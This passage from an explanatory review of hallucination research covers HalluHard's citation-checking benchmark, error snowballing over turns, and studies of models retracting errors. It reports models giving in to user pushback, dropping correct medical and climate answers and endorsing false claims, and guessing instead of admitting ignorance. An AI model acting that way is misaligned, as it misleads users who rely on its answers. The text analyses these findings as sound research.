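In the three subjects other than coding, the researchers also tell the tested model to cite its sources within the answer. Dziri and colleagues could compare each wizard's reply with a passage the wizard had selected, but in HalluHard the model picks its own source, so a checker has to find out whether that source exists and whether it backs the claim.

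The checking is automatic. A language model first extracts the atomic claims from a reply, each with its citation, and five of them go forward at random. It skips expressions of uncertainty and, in law, any case that the reply merely lists without saying what the court held. For each claim, a planning model then writes search queries and collects five results at a time, for up to five rounds, until it decides that it has enough evidence. The program downloads the most promising pages in full, including PDF files, and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. Finally a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, decides whether the source exists exactly as cited and whether it fully supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if the answer to either question is no. The hallucination rate is

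H = (hallucinated claims ÷ extracted claims that the judge could verify) × 100%

A model's rate in one subject is based on at most 1,500 claims, because each of the 100 conversations has three replies and five claims are taken from each reply.

For coding, the judge instead reads the whole reply, because a reply may define a function in one place and use it in another. A judge that saw only the second place would wrongly flag the function as invented. The judge flags a reply if any installation step, import or function call in it is invented, and H for coding is the percentage of replies flagged.

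These strict rules count a claim as a hallucination if its source supports it only in part, or if it states a court's decision correctly but gives the wrong page number. If the judge cannot find a cited case, it treats the citation as wrong. A rate of 60% therefore means that a reader who followed the citations would fail to confirm 60% of the claims, though some of those claims may be true. The rate thus measures something close to attribution as Rashkin and colleagues define it.

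To test the judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions, which took them about ten hours. They agreed on 93.5% of the decisions about whether a source existed and 92.5% of those about whether it supported the claim. The judge matched their final labels on 97.0% of the decisions about existence and 87.9% of those about support. Another automatic judge, an OpenAI model that runs its own web searches, matched them on 84.9% of the decisions about support, a difference of only about four claims.

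These percentages are less impressive than they look, because chance agreement is high when most claims fall into one category. If three-quarters of the claims are unsupported, two people who label claims at random in that proportion will agree 62.5% of the time. A judge that differs from people on one claim in eight can reliably detect a fall from 84% to 30%, but it is less reliable for small changes, such as a rise of a few points from one turn to the next.

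### The rates, with and without web search

The table gives the hallucination rates, in percent, for some of the tested models. The "thinking" version of GPT-5.2 reasons in a separate stage before it answers.

| Model and release date | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, December 2025 | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
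| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner, December 2025 | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 |

The averages are useful for ranking models, but they combine percentages of claims with percentages of replies, so they don't measure a share of either. Across only law, research and medicine, Claude Opus 4.5 averages 71.5% without web search and 30.6% with it.

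All these models date from the second half of 2025. In May 2026 the website still listed Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with web search as the strongest. It put both at about 30%, which understates the 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Later models probably do better, because newer and larger models did better within each company's range. For example, the average hallucination rate was 85.1% for the small GPT-5-nano, 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2 without the reasoning stage.

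Random word choice hardly matters in HalluHard, although it made Llama 2 much less faithful in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate averaged 60.0% when it always chose the most probable next word and 59.6% when it chose partly at random. Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's rate but left that of DeepSeek's model about the same. More reasoning had no steady effect. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, but it cited 1,073 different sources at the highest setting and 734 at the lowest. Its longer answers would therefore contain more unsupported claims.

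### Real sources that do not support the claim

A model can cite a paper that doesn't exist, or cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't make. HalluHard gives an example of the second error, in a reply about SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The reply cites the right paper but says the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper says the answers should not change over time. A reader who checks only that the paper exists would miss this error.

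The researchers report how often each check failed on the research questions. Almost every claim with a wrong citation also failed the check on support, so it helps to separate the claims whose only fault was lack of support. Subtracting the wrong citations from the total hallucination rate gives this breakdown:

| Model, research questions | Citation wrong | Citation real, claim unsupported | Claim supported |
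|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Web search removed most of the wrong citations for both models. It also halved the unsupported claims that cited real sources for Claude Opus 4.5, but barely reduced them for GPT-5.2-thinking, where they still made up nearly half of all claims.

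Part of the reason is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the judge could open from search results but the tested models could not. A model that cannot open a paper can confirm its title and authors but has to guess at the details. The researchers also noticed that Claude cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT, which more often retrieved research papers. Encyclopedia articles are ordinary web pages that a model can read in full, so some of Claude's advantage may come from using easier sources. Someone who asks a research question may prefer the papers.

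Better access to documents should help with this, and the researchers consider it the more tractable part of the problem. But web search did not help everywhere. GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate on legal questions was about the same with search (35.6%) as without it (33.5%), and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding with search. A model that finds a source still has to read it and keep to it, which the human wizards often failed to do with a single sentence.

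### Why the rate rose

The researchers attribute the rise in errors over turns to error propagation. They often saw the same wrong citations come back. To measure this, they counted how many wrong references from the first replies to the research questions reappeared later in the conversation.

| Model | Wrong references in first replies | Reappeared later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
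| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Some errors return, but not often. Of the 1,860 wrong references in the table, 137 (about 7%) reappeared. For Claude Opus 4.5, the judge checked up to 1,000 claims from the second and third replies. If each of Claude's ten repeated references appeared in one of those claims, they would make up about 1% of the sample, and GPT-5.2's 34 would make up about 3%. These are small parts of a hallucination rate of around 80%, but repeated references could account for a larger part of the increase between turns.

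The count also misses much of error propagation. It leaves out errors that build on an earlier one without repeating it, as when the tourist office's chatbot relies on the date 1910 to say that the bridge was four years old at the start of the war. It also leaves out errors that first appear in the second reply and return in the third, and new careless citations that a model may produce after reading several in its own earlier replies. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* makes this last effect plausible, since planting more errors in a long task lowered later accuracy in its experiments.

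The error rate may instead rise because the follow-up questions are narrower. In law, the researchers instruct the model that plays the user to build on the earlier conversation and to be "specific and focused on legal precedents, cases, or principles". An opening question about whether testimony is admissible lets the tested model choose the cases it can describe most accurately. A follow-up about how a particular court applied one exception to the rule removes that choice, so the error rate would rise even if the first reply had been perfect.

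The two explanations can also overlap. The model that plays the user also receives the earlier replies, so its questions can be about a case that the tested model invented. Such a question has the same effect as the visitor's "1910!" in the tourist office example.

HalluHard attributes the falling rate in coding to the questions. Conversations begin with a request to build something and narrow to fixing one function or handling one unusual case, which leaves less room for invention. Narrower questions could lower the rate in coding and raise it in law, because fixing a function requires less code while a question about an exception requires rarer knowledge. But the scoring for coding also favours short replies. Suppose that each function call has a 2% chance of being invented. A reply with 30 calls then has a 45% chance of containing at least one invented call, and a reply with five has a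 10% chance. The rate would fall as replies got shorter, even if the chance of inventing each call stayed the same.

Separating these explanations would require asking the same follow-up after a correct first reply and after a faulty one. The three-turn test doesn't include that comparison, so it shows that hallucination rates rise in conversation, but not how much of the rise comes from the model's earlier errors.

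### Obscure facts and the incentive to guess

A side experiment supports the idea that specific questions cause hallucinations on their own. The researchers wrote 350 short questions, some about invented things and some about obscure real ones. For example, they asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and for the gallery that represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, an invented artwork. For questions about research, they paired invented paper titles with real papers that had fewer than 50 citations. For each subject, art and research, they used the same question templates for real and invented items, so only the item differed.

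The models declined to answer more often when an item was invented than when it was real but obscure, in which case they tended to guess. The researchers suggest that an invented title is absent from a model's training data, while an obscure real one appears a few times, so the model recognises the name and fills in the rest with likely details. HalluHard calls this a "dangerous middle zone". The coding results fit this account. GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of its replies about Python, which is common online, and in 63.3% of those about Scala, a less common language.

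Some of the models' caution about invented items may be due to names that sound made up. One question is about the height of "Mount Everbriar", which a model might recognise as a name invented for a test. More convincing names would allow a better comparison. Even so, the result is evidence against the common impression that models will describe anything they are given a name for. Models also declined much more often on these short questions than in the long answers of the main test. GPT-5.2 declined more often with its reasoning stage than without it, especially on obscure facts, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern.

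As Iain recounts in *Why AI models hallucinate*, Adam Tauman Kalai and three colleagues argued in a paper OpenAI published in September 2025 that models guess instead of saying they don't know because training and benchmarks reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and declining earns none. Guessing is therefore the better strategy even when p is 5%, and developers who choose the model with the highest score will tend to choose one that guesses.

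If a wrong answer loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected value of p − c(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). The model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right when the penalty is one point, or more than 75% likely when the penalty is three points.

The side experiment is consistent with this argument but doesn't test it, because the researchers varied how well known the items were, not how the models were scored in training. The argument also holds only if models have some idea of how likely they are to be right. Their caution about invented items suggests that they do, at least in easy cases.

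The three-turn test doesn't reward guessing, because an admission of ignorance is not a hallucination and the extraction step leaves it out. But a model that declined nearly every question would make few claims, so it could get a low hallucination rate while being useless. Taking five claims from each reply makes long and short answers easier to compare, but it doesn't measure whether the answers helped.

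A wrong guess should arguably carry a higher penalty in a conversation than on a test of separate questions, because later turns may build on it. Grading each answer separately does not account for this.

### Comparing the same conversation with and without the error

The idea that models build on their own mistakes predates these benchmarks. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a certain number is prime. The models often gave a wrong answer first and then a false justification, for example that the number was divisible by 13. When the researchers presented the justifications as separate questions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false ones as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%. So the models often supported a wrong answer with a statement they could identify as false on its own. These errors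 built up within single replies, before the user could respond.

Philippe Laban and colleagues tested the effect of turns more directly in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025, published at ICLR in 2026). They took complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a mathematics problem and split each into pieces. The model received either the complete instructions in one message or one piece per turn. It had the same information by the end either way, so a drop in performance could not be due to later questions asking for rarer facts. Performance was on average 39% lower when the pieces arrived over several turns. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, which rules out the splitting itself as the main cause.

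Laban and colleagues found that models tended to make assumptions early, attempt a full solution before they had the necessary information, and then rely too much on that attempt. This is good evidence that a model's earlier turns can harm its later ones. It is weaker evidence of how often false facts spread, because most of the tasks asked for a working solution, not for claims about the world. When a request is incomplete, an early assumption may also be a reasonable guess that later information contradicts.

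*MM-Snowball* comes closer to the comparison that the three-turn test lacks. It describes a photograph in a list of small statements about objects, their properties and the relations between them, then makes a second version of the list in which one statement is false. A cheetah might become a leopard, or a red object an orange one. It uses the two lists to build parallel conversations, one based on the photograph and the other on the false detail. The benchmark has 4,992 conversations of six turns each, all about unedited photographs.

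The first two turns establish what the picture shows. A questioner introduces the false detail in the third turn and builds on it in the fourth and fifth. The sixth turn asks the model to look closely at the image again. Accuracy fell sharply in the third to fifth turns and recovered considerably in the sixth. Because the model had access to the picture throughout, the researchers conclude that the accumulated text had influenced its answers more than the image had.

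The recovery is encouraging for repairing conversations, because the models improved while the false statements were still in the transcript. However, asking a model to look again strongly hints that something is wrong, and a user who believes the false detail has no reason to ask. The researchers therefore also built a method that needs no such request. When the model seems uncertain, the method feeds information from the picture back into the model's intermediate calculations. Where the text and the picture conflict, it also shifts the probabilities for the next word towards what the picture shows. The method made accuracy fall much less over the conversation and required no further training.

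For a model that answers legal or medical questions from memory, the nearest equivalent to looking at the picture again is to search for the source and read it, and GPT-5.2-thinking often failed at this. Another difference is that the questioner introduces the false detail in *MM-Snowball*, so the drop in accuracy partly measures how readily a model accepts what a user tells it.

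## Medical conversations in which the user proposes another answer

A patient who gets a diagnosis from a chatbot may suggest a different one, perhaps from a website or a relative. Patients know their own symptoms best, but their naming an illness they have read about is weak evidence that they have it. If the model adopts the suggestion, it makes an unsupported claim that came from the user, unlike the repeated citations in HalluHard, which the model introduced. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how readily models adopt such suggestions, and whether they adopt right ones more often than wrong ones, in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*.

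### One question over several turns

Guo and colleagues take multiple-choice medical questions and present the options one after another. To take an invented example, a tired young woman with heavy periods has small, pale red blood cells and very little ferritin, the protein that stores iron. The right answer for the most likely cause of her anaemia is iron deficiency, and the wrong options are vitamin B12 deficiency, thalassaemia trait (an inherited blood condition) and chronic disease.

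In an ordinary exam the model sees all four options at once, but in the conversation it first chooses between iron deficiency and vitamin B12 deficiency. If it chooses iron deficiency, the user asks it to consider thalassaemia trait and either keep its answer or switch. If it keeps its answer, the user proposes chronic disease in the same way. The test ends when the model switches or the wrong options run out.

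The researchers also remove the right answer from some conversations, so that the model should say "none of the above" and keep saying it, which they call abstention. A shorter version checks whether the model will give up "none of the above" when given a good reason.

| What the model should do | First turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the right answer | Iron deficiency or vitamin B12 deficiency? | Thalassaemia trait? | Chronic disease? |
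| Keep "none of the above" | None of the above or vitamin B12 deficiency? | Thalassaemia trait? | Chronic disease? |
| Give up "none of the above" only for the right answer | None of the above or vitamin B12 deficiency? | Iron deficiency? (Or, for comparison, thalassaemia trait?) | – |

In the longer conversations, a model succeeds on a question only if it gives the target answer at every turn. For n questions, the score after turn T is

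C_T = (1/n) × Σᵢ Πₜ 1(the answer to question i at turn t is the target)

where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A single switch makes the product zero. A model with a 90% chance of choosing correctly at each of three turns would get through all three only about 73% of the time.

A model that always ranked the four causes in the same order would do equally well in both formats, because the cause it ranked first would also beat each of the others singly. Real models are less consistent, partly because Guo and colleagues let them choose words with some randomness, as in ordinary use. Each extra turn therefore gives them another chance to make a mistake.

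The study covered 17 models. Fifteen were open models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The questions came from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), the United States licensing exam (MedQA) and real cases in the journals of the American Medical Association. Each open model answered 1,200 questions from each set, and each OpenAI model answered 400. All the models answered without first writing out their reasoning.

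### What the models did

Every model did better with only one wrong option to reject than on the full question, but most did worse over a whole conversation. Average accuracy fell from 57.4% to 41.0% on MedQA, from 52.5% to 38.9% on the journal cases and from 59.3% to 42.0% on MedMCQA. Guo and colleagues report losses in accuracy and abstention of up to 30% on average, and as much as 65% for some models.

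These are the results, in percent, for some of the models on the journal cases. The last two columns cover only conversations in which the model began with "none of the above".

| Model | Right answer, all options at once | Right answer kept to the end | "None of the above" kept to the end | Switched to a wrong suggestion | Switched to the right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 76.2 | 49.0 | 20.1 | 92.9 |
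| GPT-4o | 69.2 | 52.5 | 19.2 | 53.0 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2 | 37.8 | 25.8 | 59.7 | 93.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3 | 40.9 | 38.2 | 21.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60.7 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Average of all 17 | 52.5 | 38.9 | 19.8 | 47.7 | 70.6 |

GPT-5.2 almost always kept a correct answer when the user proposed another, but it kept "none of the above" to the end in only half of the conversations. Larger models were not reliably better. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 accepted far more of the right suggestions than the 8-billion version, but also far more of the wrong ones.

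The low abstention scores are probably real, but the reported fall in abstention is doubtful. Guo and colleagues give an average fall of 32 to 37 points, depending on the benchmark. Their starting figures for abstention are identical to their accuracy figures for every model on every benchmark. The fall therefore compares how often a model kept "none of the above" with how often it answered the original question correctly, which is a different task. They also report that several large models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, chose "none of the above" no more often than chance when they saw all the options together, so much of those models' difficulty with abstaining was present before the conversation began.

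"None of the above" is also harder to maintain than a diagnosis, because choosing a diagnosis such as iron deficiency gives the model a reason to reject every other cause. A model that answers "none of the above" has rejected only vitamin B12 deficiency, so it still has to evaluate thalassaemia trait. Exam questions nearly always have a right answer, so a model trained on many of them may treat the next option as probably correct.

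Guo and colleagues describe "blind switching", in which a model gives up the answer "none of the above" equally often whether the user's suggestion is right or wrong. They interpret this as agreeing with users for the sake of agreement. The near-identical rates, at 45 to 50% or slightly above, came mainly from three models, Qwen 3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On average, the 17 models accepted 66 to 71% of right suggestions and 36 to 48% of wrong ones, so most of them distinguished between the two to some extent.

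Those three Qwen models may not have been agreeing with the user. They switched answers about half the time whatever the suggestion, whereas a model that simply agreed would switch nearly every time. They kept the right answer to the end in about 13% of conversations on two benchmarks and 6% on MedQA. Tossing a coin at every turn would give similar figures, 12.5% after three turns and 6.25% after the four turns that a five-option question requires. All three models scored between 54% and 70% when they saw the options together, so they had some medical knowledge but for some reason did not use it in this format. A technical problem with the prompts could produce the same pattern.

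### How much a change of answer tells the user

Whatever the cause, a switch is only useful evidence if the model switches more often for right suggestions than for wrong ones. Let p be the share of users' suggestions that are right, r the rate at which the model accepts right ones and w the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The share of its switches that are right is then

p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × w)

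Suppose that one in five user suggestions is right. If GPT-5.2 switched answers at the same rates as on the journal cases, about 54% of its switches would be to the right answer. The share would be 27% at the average rates for the 17 models, and 20% for Qwen 3 32B, the same as the share of all suggestions that are right. Out of 100 suggestions, the average model would adopt about 14 right answers and 38 wrong ones.

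User objections are easy to collect, and developers can reasonably use them to decide which replies to check against a source. But if the same model judges an objection without any new information, its agreement is little evidence that the user is right. A patient who is told "you're right, it could be thalassaemia" cannot tell whether the model had a good reason to change its answer.

Fixed options allow exact marking without a judge model, but they leave out much of what happens in open conversation. The user in this test names another illness and gives no reason for it. A real patient might add a symptom or a test result, which can be a good reason to change a diagnosis. The model can only keep or change its answer, whereas in an open conversation it could explain that thalassaemia trait also makes red cells small but would not by itself lower ferritin, or ask for another blood test. The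 test can't show how often models would give such explanations, whether the explanations would be accurate, or how often patients' suggestions are right. Guo and colleagues want the test repeated on records of real conversations with patients and doctors.

### Users who disagree outright

Proposing another option is a mild form of pressure. *Comparing ChatGPT and GPT-4 performance in USMLE soft skill assessments*, from 2023, describes an experiment that expressed only vague doubt and offered no alternative. The researchers gave the two models 80 questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam and followed each answer with "are you sure?". ChatGPT changed 40 of its 50 right answers and 26 of its 30 wrong ones. Only 14 of those 26 changes produced the right answer, so its score fell from 50 to 24. GPT-4 kept all its answers, 72 right and 8 wrong. The question was therefore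 useless for finding errors in either model.

Newer models still abandon correct answers when the user insists. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report on language models' answers to climate questions. The best models answered between 88% and 96% of textbook-style questions correctly, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and inventing evidence. Every model gave in, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

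Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, as Heath (2026) also reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement, which is a share of the changed answers and not of all the correct ones. If both figures describe the same test, the first objection lowered accuracy by roughly 25 to 28 points, and the claimed credentials and fake evidence lowered it only a little more. Das, in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, likewise describes the eight in ten as a share of concessions.

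The climate researchers challenged only correct answers, so changing an answer was always a mistake. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score, even though users could not correct it when it was wrong. Testing whether the content of an objection affected the models' answers would also require challenging wrong answers, as the licensing exam experiment did.

Researchers at the University of Arizona studied persuasion and correction in seven models, most of them from 2024 or earlier. University of Arizona News (2026), in *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, reports that GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation when a conversation repeated false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely. All seven were more easily misled on obscure topics, which is also where the models in HalluHard tended to guess.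 DeepSeek-R1's rank as the most persuadable model means little, because it resulted mainly from sarcastic answers that the researchers could not interpret reliably.

Four of the seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all their errors when they got a second opportunity. That doesn't necessarily make them more reliable than GPT-4, which changed nothing, because on true-or-false questions a model that reversed its answer every time someone asked would also correct every error. Some models in the Arizona study did reverse themselves repeatedly, alternately accepting and rejecting the same false statement in one conversation, which the researchers call reverberation. Guo and colleagues' test ends at the first wrong switch, so it would miss any later recovery or relapse.

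A user can also pass on a false claim without disagreeing with anything. In an account for the technology site Stuff (2026), researchers describe a test in which a model generates true and false statements about a film or book, then tries to verify them in a separate conversation. The researchers then mention one of the false statements to the model as if it were already accepted, as the visitor did with "1910!", using an opening such as "For me, I really love the scene where". The models sometimes accepted scenes that they had separately identified as false.

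### False claims that the model could recognise

A model can also fail to correct its own false claim when the user has said nothing about it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied retraction, which they define as a model acknowledging an error immediately after making it, without being asked. They gave three small open models requests such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". A possible wrong answer is Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago.

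To distinguish ignorance from a failure to retract, Yang and Jia then asked each model in a new conversation where Clinton was born and what her profession was. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's own replies contradicted it. Next, they gave the model the original request again, with the wrong answer as the start of its reply, and let it continue. They did the same with right answers. In a second set of questions, they named a celebrity's less well-known parent and asked for the child. They used a larger model to label whether each continuation contained a retraction, and its labels matched people's on 77 of 80 examples.

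| Model | Wrong answers retracted, birthplaces | Retractions that were justified, birthplaces | Wrong answers retracted, celebrities | Retractions that were justified, celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

At best, models retracted about a quarter of the errors they could recognise, but the retractions they made were usually justified. About half of the answers in the birthplace test were correct, so Llama 3.1 retracted roughly 26% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones, a ratio of about nine to one. The average model on Guo and colleagues' journal cases accepted right suggestions only one and a half times as often as wrong ones. The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but an unprompted retraction looks like better evidence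 of an error than a concession to the user. Unprompted retractions are also far too rare to protect users who never object.

Part of the reason is that the reply ends too soon. Llama 3.1 stopped immediately after the name in 74% of the birthplace examples. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name, so that the model had to continue, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers, and 83% of its retractions were justified. The continuation may mention the birthplace, which exposes the conflict. Adding "is" made no difference on the celebrity questions.

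Yang and Jia also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers just after an answer, to tell right answers from wrong ones. They trained it on 2,400 examples from other question sets. On the new questions, the probe was poor at predicting whether an answer was right, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. They call what the probe measures the model's momentary belief. Their explanation is that the model does not detect the error while it is answering, even though it can give the correct birthplace when asked separately. If they are right, training the model to be more candid would not be enough, because it is not withholding a doubt.

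To test whether this internal signal causes retraction, the researchers changed it directly. They computed a direction v by subtracting the average internal state for wrong answers from the average for right ones. When they shifted each model's state h at the end of a new answer to h − αv, where α sets the strength of the change, the models retracted more than 70% of all their answers. Shifting the state to h + αv almost eliminated retractions.

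That is good evidence of cause but a poor way to correct errors, because half of the answers were right. When "is" was also added, Llama 3.1 retracted 97% of its wrong birthplace answers, but only half of the answers it retracted were wrong. This made it about as indiscriminate as ChatGPT was when asked whether it was sure.

Further training worked better. After Yang and Jia trained Llama 3.1 on examples of when to retract an answer and when to stand by it, the model retracted 85% of its wrong birthplace answers, and 78% of its retractions were justified. Both figures were about 90% on the celebrity questions. These tests used the same kinds of question as the training, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. Yang and Jia came close to the birthplace result without retraining the model by using a separate probe to check each answer and shifting the model's internal state only where the probe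 flagged an error. Llama 3.1 then retracted 74% of its wrong answers, and 81% of its retractions were justified. The shift was the same kind as before, and the improvement came from using the probe to choose where to apply it.

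## Neural Path Hunter, which replaces wrong names in a reply

*Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system that corrects a reply before the user sees it, so nothing has to be retracted later. The system looks for names in the draft that the source does not support, replaces them with names from the source, and leaves the other words unchanged.

### A source made of triples

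The source is a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The tourist office's passage would become triples such as (Forth Bridge, crosses, Firth of Forth) and (Forth Bridge, opened in, 1890). The same person or thing can appear in many triples, so a program can follow a path through them, for example from a film to its director, then to the director's other films.

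Dziri and colleagues used OpenDialKG, a set of conversations about films, books, music and sport. Online workers talked in pairs, and one worker in each pair received facts to use from a graph of about 1.2 million triples. To check a reply, the system considers only the part of the graph within a set number of links of the person or thing under discussion. A factual sentence counts as a hallucination if no path there supports it.

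A program can apply this rule easily, but the rule also rejects true claims that are missing from the graph. *RHO (ρ)* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the same dataset. A worker correctly says that Judy Davis starred in *My Brilliant Career*, but the graph facts for that reply include only another film, *The Ref*.

Dziri and colleagues define extrinsic hallucination more broadly than Ji and colleagues do. Their definition covers any claim that matches no triple in the neighbourhood, even one that the graph contradicts, such as the claim that Jay Roach directed *Titanic*. Only a false link between two names from the neighbourhood counts as intrinsic. Their finding that most hallucinations are extrinsic therefore depends partly on this definition.

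### How the choice of words affects hallucination

Before building the system, Dziri and colleagues studied the errors it would have to fix. They trained GPT-2 on OpenDialKG, with the relevant triples in its input, and collected 1,500 replies, 300 for each of five ways of choosing words.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a separate rule picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word. Beam search develops several versions of the reply in parallel and keeps the most probable one overall. Top-20 sampling picks at random from the 20 most probable words, favoring the more probable ones. Nucleus sampling does the same with the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9.

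Three people judged each reply, and the majority decided. "Generic" again means a reply that conveys no facts.

| Way of choosing words | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Both | All hallucinated | Faithful | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 17.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 21.3% | 69.0% | 9.7% |
| Beam search | 18.3% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 25.7% | 68.0% | 6.3% |
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 25.3% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 31.7% | 64.7% | 3.7% |
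| Nucleus, 0.5 | 23.3% | 5.3% | 4.3% | 33.0% | 59.9% | 7.0% |
| Top-20 | 28.3% | 7.0% | 5.0% | 40.3% | 55.0% | 4.7% |

The gap between greedy choice and top-20 sampling is much too large to be due to chance. Das, Saha and Srihari (2023), in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, repeated most of the study with 200 replies per method and got similar totals: 21.1% for greedy choice, 20.6% for beam search, and 31.6% and 36.9% for nucleus sampling at 0.9 and 0.5. In both studies, nucleus sampling did slightly worse at 0.5 than at 0.9, although 0.5 leaves fewer words to choose from. The samples are too small to tell whether that difference is real. Greedy choice did better partly because it produced more generic replies, which make no claims that could be wrong.

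These results come from a model that had the facts in front of it, so the supported name was often the most probable one. When a model answers from memory, its most probable name may itself be wrong. Developers usually control randomness with a setting called temperature, τ. If the model gives word i the raw score zᵢ, the probability of choosing that word is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

If three names have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, the most likely name rises to 78% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 47% at 2. It remains the most likely at both temperatures, whether or not it is correct. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) treats a low temperature as a way to make replies more repeatable, not as a remedy for missing or outdated knowledge.

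*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined errors that models make confidently. At a temperature of 0.7, a Mistral model repeated the same wrong name in 68% of new samples and a Qwen model did so in 72%, while the right name appeared in fewer than 7.1% of samples. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists greedy choice and low temperature among the causes of hallucination because they reinforce whatever associations a model learned in training. This fits the GPT-2 results if greedy choice helps when the source is in the input but not when the model has learned something false. In HalluHard, where models had to recall or search for their own sources, random choice made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.5.

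With greedy decoding, about one in five GPT-2 replies still contained a hallucination. The training conversations are one likely reason, as with Wizard of Wikipedia. In OpenDialKG, 54.8% of the workers' replies mention names that neither the conversation nor the nearby graph supports. Most of GPT-2's errors also involved wrong names, so Dziri and colleagues designed Neural Path Hunter to replace those names.

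### From a suspect name to a new one

In one conversation, the speakers have established that Roald Dahl wrote *The Witches*. GPT-2 adds that he wrote *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, which are both by H. G. Wells.

A classifier called the critic first reads the draft, the recent conversation and the relevant triples, and marks each word as suspect or not. There was no large set of drafts with the wrong names marked, so Dziri and colleagues made one by corrupting human replies. In 60% of cases they replaced a name with another of the same type from outside the neighbourhood, such as one person with another. In the rest they swapped subject and object, which turns "Crescendo was written by Becca Fitzpatrick" into "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo".

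In the Dahl reply, the critic marks both titles, and the system blanks them out. A language model then reads the conversation, the triples and the remaining words of the reply, and computes a list of numbers, hᵢ, that represents what belongs in gap i. A second language model turns this into a query:

qᵢ = LM(W[eᵢ₋₁; hᵢ])

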